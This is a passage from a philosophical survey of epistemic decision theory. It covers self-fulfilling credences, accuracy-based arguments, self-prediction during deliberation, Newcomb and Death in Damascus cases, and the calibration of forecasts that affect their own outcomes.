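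The formula with fixed weights agrees with conditionalization. But it gives credence 1 an expected penalty of 0.5, although the student knows that credence 1 would be perfectly accurate if she had it. This penalty comes from including situations in which credence 1 is wrong, but she could never have that credence in those situations. Carr concludes that the formula scores a list of numbers in situations where nobody believes them, rather than measuring the expected accuracy of anyone's state of mind. The same is true of the argument that incoherent credences always have a more accurate rival, which is how Caie could use accuracy to argue against coherence.

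Carr therefore sees a dilemma. If rational people aim for accurate credences, they will sometimes have to break the rules that accuracy was supposed to justify. But if they should always follow the rules, the aim of accuracy can't explain why. Carr prefers to keep the rules. The teacher's news doesn't favour success over failure, so a credence of 1/2 seems at least permissible. It would also be strange if the evidence supported certainty in either direction but nothing in between. And the student might have excellent evidence that she is the kind of person who stays uncertain.

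James Joyce had earlier suggested that one can approve of choosing a credence while criticising the state that results. That may work in Caie's case, where the most accurate choice leads to incoherence. But Carr points out that it doesn't work in the student's case, because a credence of 1 isn't wrong in itself. One could only criticise how she reached it, and one can't both recommend that change of mind and condemn it.

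Konek and Levinstein have a partial answer to the dilemma. Suppose a man wants to give his partner something she wants. He could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks, which would almost guarantee a match. Or he could pay attention to her and buy what he thinks she already wants. The second policy will sometimes fail but is still the better way to choose a present, because the present is supposed to suit her. They argue that rational credences are similarly a means to the right kind of accuracy, which comes from fitting credences to the world.

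In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen replies with an analogy to a car dealer. The dealer can buy either of two cars that have the same market value today, but one is new and will lose value as soon as he owns it. A car is valuable to him because of its price, however it came to have that price, but he should still consider how buying it will affect the price. Similarly, even if a credence is good only because it is accurate, a person trying to acquire accurate credences should consider how adopting one will affect its accuracy.

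Marxen's reply works against Konek and Levinstein's claim that epistemic rules are good means of acquiring accuracy, but not against the more modest claim that accuracy is the standard for judging a credence someone already has. The modest claim, however, comes close to Carr's conclusion. When credences neither affect the truth nor give evidence about it, all three formulas agree, and an incoherent person gives up accuracy and gains nothing in return. When the formulas disagree, something other than the pursuit of accuracy has to explain why she should stay coherent and conditionalize. Konek and Levinstein explain this with the idea of fit, which gives the right answers in Greaves's cases, though someone who values accuracy as an outcome will ask why it should matter how accuracy is achieved.

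### Other ways of refusing the bribe

In a 2018 paper Joyce offered another reply, which limits what expected accuracy can rule out. As Marxen describes it, Joyce regards credences as instruments for making estimates and pricing bets, so a person must be able to keep using the ones she adopts. More accurate rival credences count against hers only if she would still think them best after adopting them. Emily's bribed state fails this test, because she would immediately see that believing in the child as well would be more accurate. She couldn't rely on her supposed certainty that the lawn was empty when deciding whether to kick a ball hard across it. A partial bribe fails for the same reason.

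So Joyce's condition blocks Imps, but it doesn't rescue conditionalization in the handstand case. A credence of 1 has higher expected accuracy than 1/2, and the yoga student will still think it best once she adopts it. She would therefore be irrational to stay at 1/2, where conditionalization puts her.

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Selim Berker (2013) objects to the trade itself. He compares accuracy-based theories to ethical theories that allow harming one person to benefit others. He argues that whether a person should hold a belief does not depend on how it affects the truth of her other beliefs. This gives a simple explanation of why Emily should believe her eyes and why Charlie should believe that the colleague is guilty.

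Joyce and Weatherson answer that the same principle would undermine the accuracy argument for probabilism. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. If he raises both to 0.5, his average Brier penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains, but his credence in the false proposition becomes less accurate. If he may never make one credence less accurate to improve the total, he can refuse to become coherent. The principle is less of a threat to the argument for conditionalization. With the Brier score, a coherent person who plans to conditionalize expects the best result for each proposition separately, so she doesn't have to accept a worse result for one to get a better result for another.

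Berker may not mind losing the argument for probabilism, since he doubts that accuracy is the foundation of other epistemic standards. His principle also doesn't help with Leap or the handstand case, which involve only one proposition.

Richard Pettigrew (2018) accepts the bribe. According to Marxen, he thinks we judge credences by checking whether they fit the evidence. This rule of thumb is much easier to use than calculating expected accuracy, and it gives the same answer whenever a credence doesn't affect its own accuracy. It fails in bizarre cases such as Imps, so our intuitions about those cases don't count for much. Pettigrew can keep the claim that rational credences aim at accuracy. But he can use it to defend probabilism and conditionalization only in ordinary cases, so it matters how rare the exceptions are.

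### How often expected accuracy and evidence conflict

Marxen argues that the exceptions are common. A basketball player about to shoot knows that she has about a 30% chance of scoring. Great confidence would hardly raise that chance, but if she became sure that she would miss, she would change her technique and miss. Her evidence supports a credence of about 0.7 that she will miss, with an expected penalty of 0.21. If she were certain of missing, her penalty would be close to 0. To maximise expected accuracy, she would therefore have to be certain of missing and nearly certain of whatever depends on the miss, such as her team losing a close game.

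Joyce's condition doesn't prevent this, because once she is sure that she will miss, she has no reason to think another credence would be more accurate. Konek and Levinstein's rule does better, since it permits both 0.7 and certainty. She could then use her preference for scoring to choose 0.7, as fixed-point decision theory recommends. Even if expected accuracy is a good reason to avoid credences that would be wrong, the example makes it look like a bad way to choose among those that would be right.

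The case of Sony is one of Marxen's weaker examples. Sony is due to take a mathematics course and will do well if he does some unpleasant preparation. He will do it unless he becomes very pessimistic, and judging by his past, there is an even chance that he will become that pessimistic. Marxen thinks that Sony should have a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly, and objects that choosing the credence with the highest expected accuracy rules this out. But if Sony knows that his credence is 0.5 and will stay there, he knows that he won't be very pessimistic, so he will do the preparation and should expect to do well. A credence of 0.5 makes sense only while he doesn't know how pessimistic he will become. If he does know, the credences that match his chances of doing badly are close to 0 and close to 1, and accuracy doesn't require him to choose the pessimistic one.

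Pettigrew's reply is also more plausible for weak effects than for strong ones. The patient whose chance rose by a quarter of a point for each point of confidence had to move from 0.8 to 0.95 to maximise her expected accuracy. If her chance rose by only a fiftieth of a point, with the fixed point still at 0.8, she would have to move only to about 0.806. The rule of thumb about fitting the evidence would be wrong by less than she could notice. The effects that psychologists have found when people predict their own behaviour are mostly small, though we can learn little about the slope from those studies. Marxen's cases are different because they involve a sudden change in behaviour when someone becomes certain. Similar cases are easy to think of, such as a person who buys a ticket because she is certain that she will take a holiday.

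Pursuing accuracy over a longer period may also conflict with following the evidence. In another of Marxen's cases, a physicist named Tamara receives strong evidence from the police that her son has committed a terrible crime. If she believes it, she will be too distressed to finish a grant application, and will never answer the research questions that the grant would pay for. If she disbelieves it, she will make one serious mistake now but have many additional accurate credences later. If the aim is accuracy, and later accuracy counts as much as present accuracy, she should reject the evidence about her son.

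Joyce and Weatherson reject such trade-offs. They think we should have the credences that best track the truth now, and they doubt that this rule should be called "consequentialism", since consequentialists about ordinary choices recommend unpleasant medicine for the sake of later health. *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, a review of the volume that contains Joyce's and Pettigrew's 2018 papers, likewise criticizes technical work for sometimes obscuring what the dispute over consequentialism is about. Marxen challenges Joyce and Weatherson to explain why only present accuracy should count if a rational person aims at accuracy. Konek and Levinstein can answer more easily, because they can say that if Tamara believed her son was innocent, her credence would fit her evidence badly, however many discoveries it made possible.

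## Predicting one's own decision while making it

A person who hasn't yet made up her mind is uncertain about something she is about to settle herself. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to order red or white wine. Her friends may think it 70% likely that she will order red. Philosophers disagree about whether she can reasonably think so too before she has decided.

### The case against having a credence

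Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to have credences about acts under one's own control. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends two versions of this view. On the weak version, a person who is still deliberating must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. On the strong version, she should have no credence about which option she will choose. Both versions allow other people to have credences about her choice, and her to have them when she isn't deliberating.

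The main argument is about bets. One way to measure someone's credence that something will happen is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet that returns £1 if it does. Suppose the woman slightly prefers red, and someone offers her a bet that pays £1 if she orders it. She gains by buying the bet at any price below £1 and then ordering red. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will order red. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option, so she has nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every choice where she preferred one option, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have a credence about what she will order.

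In Spohn's version, the price she would pay for a bet depends on what she would gain, not on how likely she is to act. If switching to white would lose her only 5p worth of enjoyment, she would pay up to 95p for a bet that returns £1 if she orders white. She would also pay up to £1 for the bet on red. These prices add up to £1.95, so they can't both be her credences. Spohn adds that credences about her own choice would be useless anyway, because she needs to know how good each wine would be, and that doesn't depend on how likely she is to order it.

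Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that the trouble comes from equating credences with betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice interferes with the choice in a similar way. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, had also criticised the betting argument, and thought that the price should come from considering the bet on its own, not combined with an act. Levi answers that the woman can consider it on its own only if she doesn't control which wine she orders, and then she isn't deliberating. He also says that he always meant the argument to depend on equating credences with prices. That makes the argument consistent, but it gives someone who rejects the equation no reason to accept the conclusion.

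Hájek also gives positive reasons for allowing these credences. While the woman is deciding, she can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. If someone is choosing between two jobs and one employer adds $10,000 to the salary, she would naturally think herself more likely to take that job. A ban on such credences would also rule out credences about other things. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry.

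Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps in credence are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. Saying that her credence is 75% would be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new one. Liu and Price think that someone making a decision is likewise still revising her opinion about what she will do.

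Liu and Price's deeper reason, which follows Richard Moran, is that a person normally answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what she ought to do, much as she answers a question about her beliefs by considering what is true. Suppose a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order it. If the guest is still choosing, the second question only repeats the first. Liu and Price accept that he could keep a record of his earlier inclinations, or have a phone that predicts his order. Whether to call the record or the prediction his credence seems largely a question of terminology.

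Philosophers agree more about how to use such a credence. James Joyce thinks people can have credences about their own acts, but he agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he says there is no need to ban the credences to prevent this mistake, because it is enough to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of how good the act would be. But that probability can enter indirectly if the act is evidence about something else that matters, such as what another person has predicted.

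### Predictions that the chooser need not accept

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that there is something odd about telling a person what she is going to choose. Suppose a scientist works out from the woman's brain state that she will order red, and tells nobody. The prediction may be correct, but it is about a brain that hasn't heard it. If she came to believe it, her brain would be in a different state.

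The scientist could allow for this and look for a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. MacKay argued that she may be just as right to reject even this prediction as to accept it, because it is correct only if she believes it. He concluded that, before she chooses, there is no complete prediction that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject, even if her brain is entirely mechanical.

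Suppose the woman has a 90% chance of ordering red if she hears no forecast or ignores the one she hears. She dislikes being predictable, so her response function is 1 − x/2, which gives her chance of ordering red if she accepts a forecast of x. The scientist's private forecast of 90% is right, but if she accepted it, her chance would fall to 55%. A forecast of two-thirds would be right if she accepted it. If she ignored it, her chance would still be 90%, so the forecast would be wrong and ignoring it would not be a mistake.

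MacKay's conclusion is convincing for a full description of her brain, but for a prediction of her choice alone, it holds only if her belief about the choice affects what she chooses. If the scientist tells her that she won't drink petrol, she would be right to believe it and wrong not to. Believing it changes her brain slightly, but it doesn't change what she does.

### Knowing by intending

People usually know what they are about to do without studying themselves. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. She held that a person can know the second without observing herself or inferring it from evidence. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". If the person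 doesn't take the walk, the mistake may be in her action rather than her statement, as it was for Anscombe's shopper who bought margarine instead of the butter on his list.

David Velleman's account in *Practical Reflection* (1989) is closer to the theory of self-fulfilling beliefs. He thinks an intention is a kind of belief. People want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. The woman's belief that she will order red therefore provides its own evidence, like the belief that the eccentric millionaire would reward. Anscombe would deny that evidence has this role. For her, practical knowledge is a different way of knowing, not an ordinary belief with an unusual cause.

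A well-known example from Donald Davidson is a problem for both accounts. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doubts that the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. So people can intend to do something without knowing or believing that they will succeed. The example is less of a problem if intentions can come with credences below 1. According to Liu and Price, Joyce follows Velleman in treating intentions as beliefs that justify themselves, and represents a partly formed intention as a credence between 0 and 1. Making a decision can then be a gradual change in that credence. Anyone who accepts this can agree with Moran that we know what we will do by deciding, and still assign numbers to the stages before the decision is complete.

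### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case where a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Her choice now can't change what is in it.

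Evidential decision theory tells her to weigh each outcome by how likely it is, given that she performs the act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works this out for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is worth

0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $900,000,

and taking both is worth

0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000.

Causal decision theory uses her present credence q that the million is in the opaque box, without conditioning on her act. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so on this theory she should take both.

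One reason to take both boxes, as Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, is that the woman knows she would prefer both if she could look inside, whatever she saw. It therefore seems sensible for her to defer to the choice she would make with that information. Medical versions of the problem strengthen the case. *Egan and Agents* quotes Huw Price's example of Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause them, but a condition that precedes a migraine also makes people eat chocolate. Abstaining would be evidence that Coco won't get a migraine, but it wouldn't prevent one, and most people think he should eat the chocolate.

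Evidential theorists can respond to Coco's case with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the condition works by giving him a craving, he can notice the craving. Eating the chocolate then gives him no further evidence about whether he will have a migraine, just as the driver's confidence gave him no further evidence once he had taken a breath test. If this defence works, Coco should eat the chocolate on the evidential theory too. It is less clear that the woman in Newcomb's problem can notice anything that would have the same effect.

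The main argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually leave with a million dollars, and everyone can foresee this. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has rewarded irrationality. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) adds a case where evidential theorists predictably end up poorer. Mary bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. Whichever she is told, evidential reasoning favors the Red Sox, because that bet wins more and loses less. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

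Other examples go against the causal theory. Kment discusses one from Arif Ahmed in which a person is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Let P be the claim that they determine that she won't raise her arm. Her bets are:

| Act | If P is true | If P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

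She can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more whether or not P is true, so the standard causal theory tells her to raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Kment concludes that she should reason evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and causally on the assumption that they don't. The examples suggest that we can't defend either theory over the other just by comparing who ends up richer.

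The woman's credence about her own choice affects how much she expects to win. If her credence that she will take only the opaque box is r, her credence that it contains the million should be 0.1 + 0.8r. Each extra percentage point of confidence therefore raises her expected winnings by $8,000, whichever option she considers. Gallow warns in *Decision and foreknowledge* against mistaking this for control over the money. She controls what it is reasonable for her to believe about the box by leaning towards one option, but she does not control what is in it. In causal terms, taking both boxes is still worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so her self-prediction never changes the theory's recommendation.

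### Death in Damascus

In a story by Gibbard and Harper, a man's prediction of his own choice changes what causal decision theory advises. The man is in Damascus and learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city the man would be in and wrote it down. The man can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will die if Death is waiting in the city he chooses.

Suppose that living is worth 10 to him, the trip to Aleppo costs 1, and Death's predictions are always right. Let p be his credence that he will stay. His credence that Death is in Damascus must then also be p. By the causal calculation, staying saves his life if Death is in Aleppo, and going saves it if Death is in Damascus, so the two options are worth

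staying: 10(1 − p)

going: 10p − 1.

If he is certain that he will stay, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 9. If he is certain that he will go, staying is worth 10 and going is worth −1. So as he becomes confident of either choice, the other looks better. If p is his credence that he will stay, the options are equal when 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1, which gives p = 0.55, and each is then worth 4.5.

The evidential theory has no such difficulty. Given that he stays, Death is in Damascus and he gets 0. Given that he goes, Death is in Aleppo and he gets −1 because of the trip. On this theory, then, he should stay.

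### Deliberating in small steps

If the man became certain of whichever option looked better, he would change his mind for ever. Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), described a more gradual process, in which a person adjusts credences about acts and learns from the adjustments. Applied to this case, each round has four steps:

1. The man uses his credence that he will stay to estimate where Death is.
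2. He calculates the value of staying and the value of going.
3. He calculates the value of his present state of indecision, which is the average of the two, weighted by how likely he is to choose each.
4. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will choose an option that is better than this average, and starts again.

Skyrms considered several rules for the last step. In one of them, if going is better than the average by an amount a, the new credence in staying is

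kp/(k + a),

where k measures how cautiously he deliberates. Suppose k is 20 and he begins 90% confident that he will stay. Staying is worth 1 and going is worth 8, so his present state is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. Going is better than this by 6.3. His credence in staying therefore falls to 18/26.3, or about 0.68, and he repeats the calculation.

| Round | Credence that he will stay | Value of staying | Value of going |
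| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 3.16 | 5.84 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 3.73 | 5.27 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 4.02 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 4.29 | 4.71 |
| 10 | 0.553 | 4.47 | 4.53 |

If he starts at 10% instead, the same process takes him up to about 54% after ten rounds, so he moves toward the equilibrium at 55% from either side. But when k is 1, a man who starts at 90% drops to 12%, returns to 90% and keeps swinging between the two, much as Alice did with her most reactive boss.

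These calculations are a strong reply to Spohn's claim that credences about acts are useless. The man uses his inclination as evidence of where Death is, which matters to his choice. He never reasons that he should stay because he is likely to stay. One could call the numbers degrees of intention instead of credences, but the man would still need them.

### The psychopath button

Egan argued in 2007 that cases like this show that causal decision theory is wrong. In his best-known example, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he very much doesn't want to die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks pressing it would be irrational. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support him.

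Arntzenius puts numbers on a version of the case. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. At first Paul thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so by the causal calculation pressing is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

But he also thinks that if he presses, there is a 90% chance that he is one. Once he is sure that he will press, pressing is worth

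0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

If he then becomes sure that he won't press, his credence that he is a psychopath falls to zero and pressing is worth 10 again. The equilibrium is where pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. That happens when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99, or about 10%. (The paper prints slightly different figures for the equilibrium, apparently by mistake.)

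Under the evidential theory, Paul should not press, because −89 is less than 0. This is the popular answer, but the same theory gives what many people consider the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified evidential theory intended to give the answer many people favour in both cases. Paul first checks whether his acts would mislead him about a fact they can't affect. If they would, he gives that fact the same probability whatever he does.

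Causal theorists have mostly replied that Egan stops the calculation too early. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, says that Egan has people commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts will cause. The figure of 8.9 leaves out the evidence Paul would get from noticing that he was inclined to press. Joyce's general principle, quoted in the online post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, is that a person should act on her estimates only if they take account of all the relevant evidence she can get for free.

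### From an equilibrium to an act

It is harder to say what Paul should do once he has finished deliberating, because he is about 10% confident that he will press the button but must either press it or not.

Arntzenius starts from the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. Paul would regret either decision as soon as he had made it, so Arntzenius says that rational deliberation ends in the equilibrium credences. He calls these a "mixed decision", a term from game theory, where it usually means leaving the choice to a random device. Paul has no such device in his head, and if he had a real one, using it would be a further option. So for Arntzenius, making a mixed decision just means ending deliberation with those credences. He therefore assesses Paul's credences about his acts without saying which act is rational, and he admits this is odd.

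Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal. Joyce says that when the options are equally good in equilibrium, a person may choose any of them. This at least gives Paul some guidance, but it permits him to press the button, which Egan and most of the people polled think is irrational.

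Another difficulty arises just before Paul presses. He then knows that he will press, so his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 90%, and pressing looks terrible. If this new evidence counts as free, he has to go back to deliberating and can never press. If it doesn't count, Joyce needs a reason for deliberation to end before it arrives. One possible reason is that Paul gets this evidence only by choosing, when it is too late to use it. That is plausible for a sudden choice, but not if he has a minute to think with his finger over the button.

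Indecision can also be harmful in itself. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* considers the idea that decision theory should recommend indecision rather than an act in unstable cases. Wolfgang Schwarz objects with a variation in which Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, and Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up undecided. With the values above, settling on Damascus gives him a 40% chance of survival, worth 4, and settling on Aleppo is worth 3. Neither choice is stable, because once he has settled on one city the other looks better. Yet he would do better to commit to either city than to deliberate until he reaches an undecided equilibrium and is killed.

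Ahmed made a related objection in 2014. Suppose a merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where the man goes, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. The man will certainly die if he chooses for himself, but he has an even chance of living if he uses the coin. Allowing for the possible trip, the coin is worth 4.5 minus the fee. In the equilibrium described above, staying and going are also worth 4.5 each by the causal calculation, which therefore implies that he should refuse to pay anything.

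*Dicing with death* replies that a follower of the causal theory can't settle on staying in Damascus, because Aleppo looks better as soon as he leans towards staying. He ends up evenly split between the cities and certain that he won't toss the coin. That answers the complaint that the theory tells him to stay and be killed, but it doesn't make refusing the coin look any wiser. He is turning down an even chance of survival, knowing that nobody who does so survives. A causal theorist has to insist that Death's location is already settled, so the man may well survive by choosing a city himself, even though he is certain that he will die.

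Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take such cases as evidence against both theories. Under their functional decision theory, the right output of a person's decision procedure is the one that would lead to the best result, assuming that a good predictor has anticipated it. Death will be wherever the procedure sends the man, so he should stay where he is and save the cost of the trip. In Newcomb's problem, the theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Accepting the theory requires treating the predictor's past act as though it depended on the output of a procedure that the person runs later, and causal theorists see no such dependence.

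### Where deliberation starts

In Death in Damascus, the man's initial credence about what he will do makes no difference as long as he deliberates cautiously, because there is only one equilibrium. It does matter if, instead of Death, a friend who has correctly predicted which city he will choose is waiting there with a present worth 10. If p is his credence that he will stay, staying is worth 10p and going is worth 9 − 10p. These are equal at p = 0.45, but this equilibrium is repelling, so deliberation moves him away from it. If he starts at 50%, he becomes certain that he will stay and gets 10, but if he starts at 40%, he becomes certain that he will go and gets 9.

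Arntzenius deals with this by adding that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium with the highest utility. This resembles fixed-point decision theory, which also chooses the best of several self-consistent credences. It gives the right answer about the friend, but it makes the gradual process much less important, because an ideal reasoner would have to compare all the equilibria, including any that step-by-step deliberation would never reach. Skyrms's process is more realistic, including about how people get stuck with an inferior choice.

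The starting point also matters to the tickle defence. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey hoped that an evidential theorist who knew her own mind well enough would take both of Newcomb's boxes, because her choice would give her no evidence beyond what she already knew about her beliefs and desires. Huttegger describes how Skyrms tested this. Let x be her credence that she will take both boxes. Skyrms assumed that her act gives less additional evidence the more certain she is of it. For example, suppose that choosing only the opaque box, compared with choosing both, raises the probability of the million by 3.2x(1 − x). This is 0.8 when she is undecided (x = 0.5) and approaches zero as she becomes certain either way.

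By evidential reasoning, she should lean towards taking only the opaque box whenever the increase is above 0.001, and so worth more than $1,000. This holds for every x between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. Unless she begins almost certain that she will take both boxes, she therefore ends up about 99.97% confident that she will take only one. Her self-knowledge doesn't lead her to take both boxes, which is the choice causal decision theorists recommend.

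Huttegger shows that dropping one of the assumptions Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey gives plausible models in which evidential deliberation does lead to taking both boxes. On his account, evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The two theories agree more widely than Skyrms's result suggested, but their agreement depends on how thinking about a choice changes the evidence that the choice provides.

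## Judging calibration when predictions shape outcomes

People who rely on a forecaster can rarely follow her reasoning, so they check her record. If it rained on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain, they trust her the next time she says 70%. But a stock tipster can have the same record as a good meteorologist because his followers buy whatever he recommends, which raises the price. A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, and a medical model can stay calibrated even when doctors' reliance on it causes patients to die.

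### Why a coherent forecaster expects a good record

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose she starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather, conditionalizes on each day's weather as she sees it, and gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day. A critic picks days on which to test her. He can use any rule, as long as he decides whether to include each day before its weather is known. Let p be the proportion of the picked days on which it rains, and π her average forecast for those days. Dawid's theorem is that she assigns probability 1 to p − π tending to zero as the number of picked days grows. Picking the days with forecasts near 30% gives the usual test of calibration, but the critic could also pick Mondays, or days after rain.

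Her own credences give the outcome minus the forecast an expected value of zero every day, whatever has happened before. Her errors are therefore like the winnings from a long series of fair bets, and their average tends to zero.

This certainty means that a coherent forecaster has to put a poor record down to bad luck. Suppose that every evening she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that over many days the maximum has been above it 80% of the time. Anyone else would conclude that her figures are too low, but she can't coherently raise tonight's figure because of the record, since she already knew about it when she chose that figure. Dawid concluded that a forecaster who corrects such forecasts by their past record is incoherent. The witness at the line-up can correct her judgement coherently, because she hadn't seen the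 figures on witnesses when she first made it. Dawid saw his result as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster would be so sure of her own calibration.

### A rule that defeats every fixed method

Dawid doubted that any starting probabilities could make a forecaster calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Suppose that after a forecast of x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x if x is higher. This function has no fixed point, meaning that no forecast equals the chance of rain that follows it. If the forecaster keeps using the same number, the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast approaches a different number.

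The usual example now uses a simpler rule: it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. This is the scanner that paid Alice, repeated every day. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot tests forecasters against this rule by separating days with forecasts below 1/2 from the rest. It snows every day in the first group and never in the second. A forecaster is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points on average in whichever group her forecasts fall.

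Dawid's theorem is still true, because a coherent forecaster is certain that the weather won't follow this rule for ever. If it did, she would have given each day's actual weather a probability of at most 1/2. Her starting probability for the first 20 days is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million, and that limit halves with each further day. If her method is fixed, she can't coherently have even a 1% credence that the weather will always follow the rule, although someone may have told her that it will. Similarly, Alice couldn't be coherent if she knew both the scanner's rule and her own credence.

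Belot also proves that every forecasting method fails these two tests on sequences of weather that are "typical" in the topological sense, which doesn't mean that most forecasters fail in practice. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending the sequence. A player who wants to spoil the forecasting record can always do so by following the contrary rule for long enough on each turn. Real weather has no such player, but an audience that reads the forecast and reacts against it might behave like one.

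### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) avoided the problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* by letting the forecaster choose her probabilities partly at random. They proved that she can then guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Some journals had rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, presents a short proof he first gave in 1995. The proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who draws her forecast at random, and a rainmaker, who controls the weather and wants to spoil her record. The rainmaker remembers everything that has happened and may know the odds of each forecast, but he must choose the weather without seeing which one she drew.

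1. Allow only a limited set of forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, and a fixed number of days. Each player then has a finite number of strategies.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. She would know the chance of rain each day and could announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed number. Over enough days she would be nearly calibrated.
3. She therefore has a good reply to each of his strategies. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, when players in a finite game can randomise, she must also have a single strategy that does as well against all of them.

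Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. This means 1,000 days are enough for a gap of ten percentage points, and a million days are enough for a gap of one point.

A forecaster can use this strategy without understanding the weather, so a calibrated record is weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call the process "backcasting" because it involves choosing forecasts whose errors will tend to cancel earlier ones. Foster and Hart (2023) separate calibration from knowledge by splitting the average Brier penalty into the calibration error and the variation in outcomes among days with the same forecast. The forecaster who said 30% every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has no calibration error, so her whole penalty of 0.21 comes from that variation. Foster and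 Vohra's method makes only the calibration error small.

The method also works only if the randomly chosen forecast stays secret until the outcome is settled. But voters, depositors and doctors respond to the forecast they read. If they respond by the contrary rule, a forecaster who chooses between 40% and 60% at random is wrong every time, just as she would be without randomizing.

Foster and Hart deal with this by weakening the standard. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 49.9% separately from days with 50.1%, whereas their "continuous calibration" blends nearby forecasts. A forecaster can guarantee the weaker standard without randomising, even if everybody sees her forecast first. Foster and Hart think this loses little, since someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should treat 49.9% and 50.1% almost alike. That is reasonable in the umbrella case, but when an audience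 changes its behaviour at 50%, the difference between those two forecasts matters, and blending obscures it.

### Stable and optimal predictors

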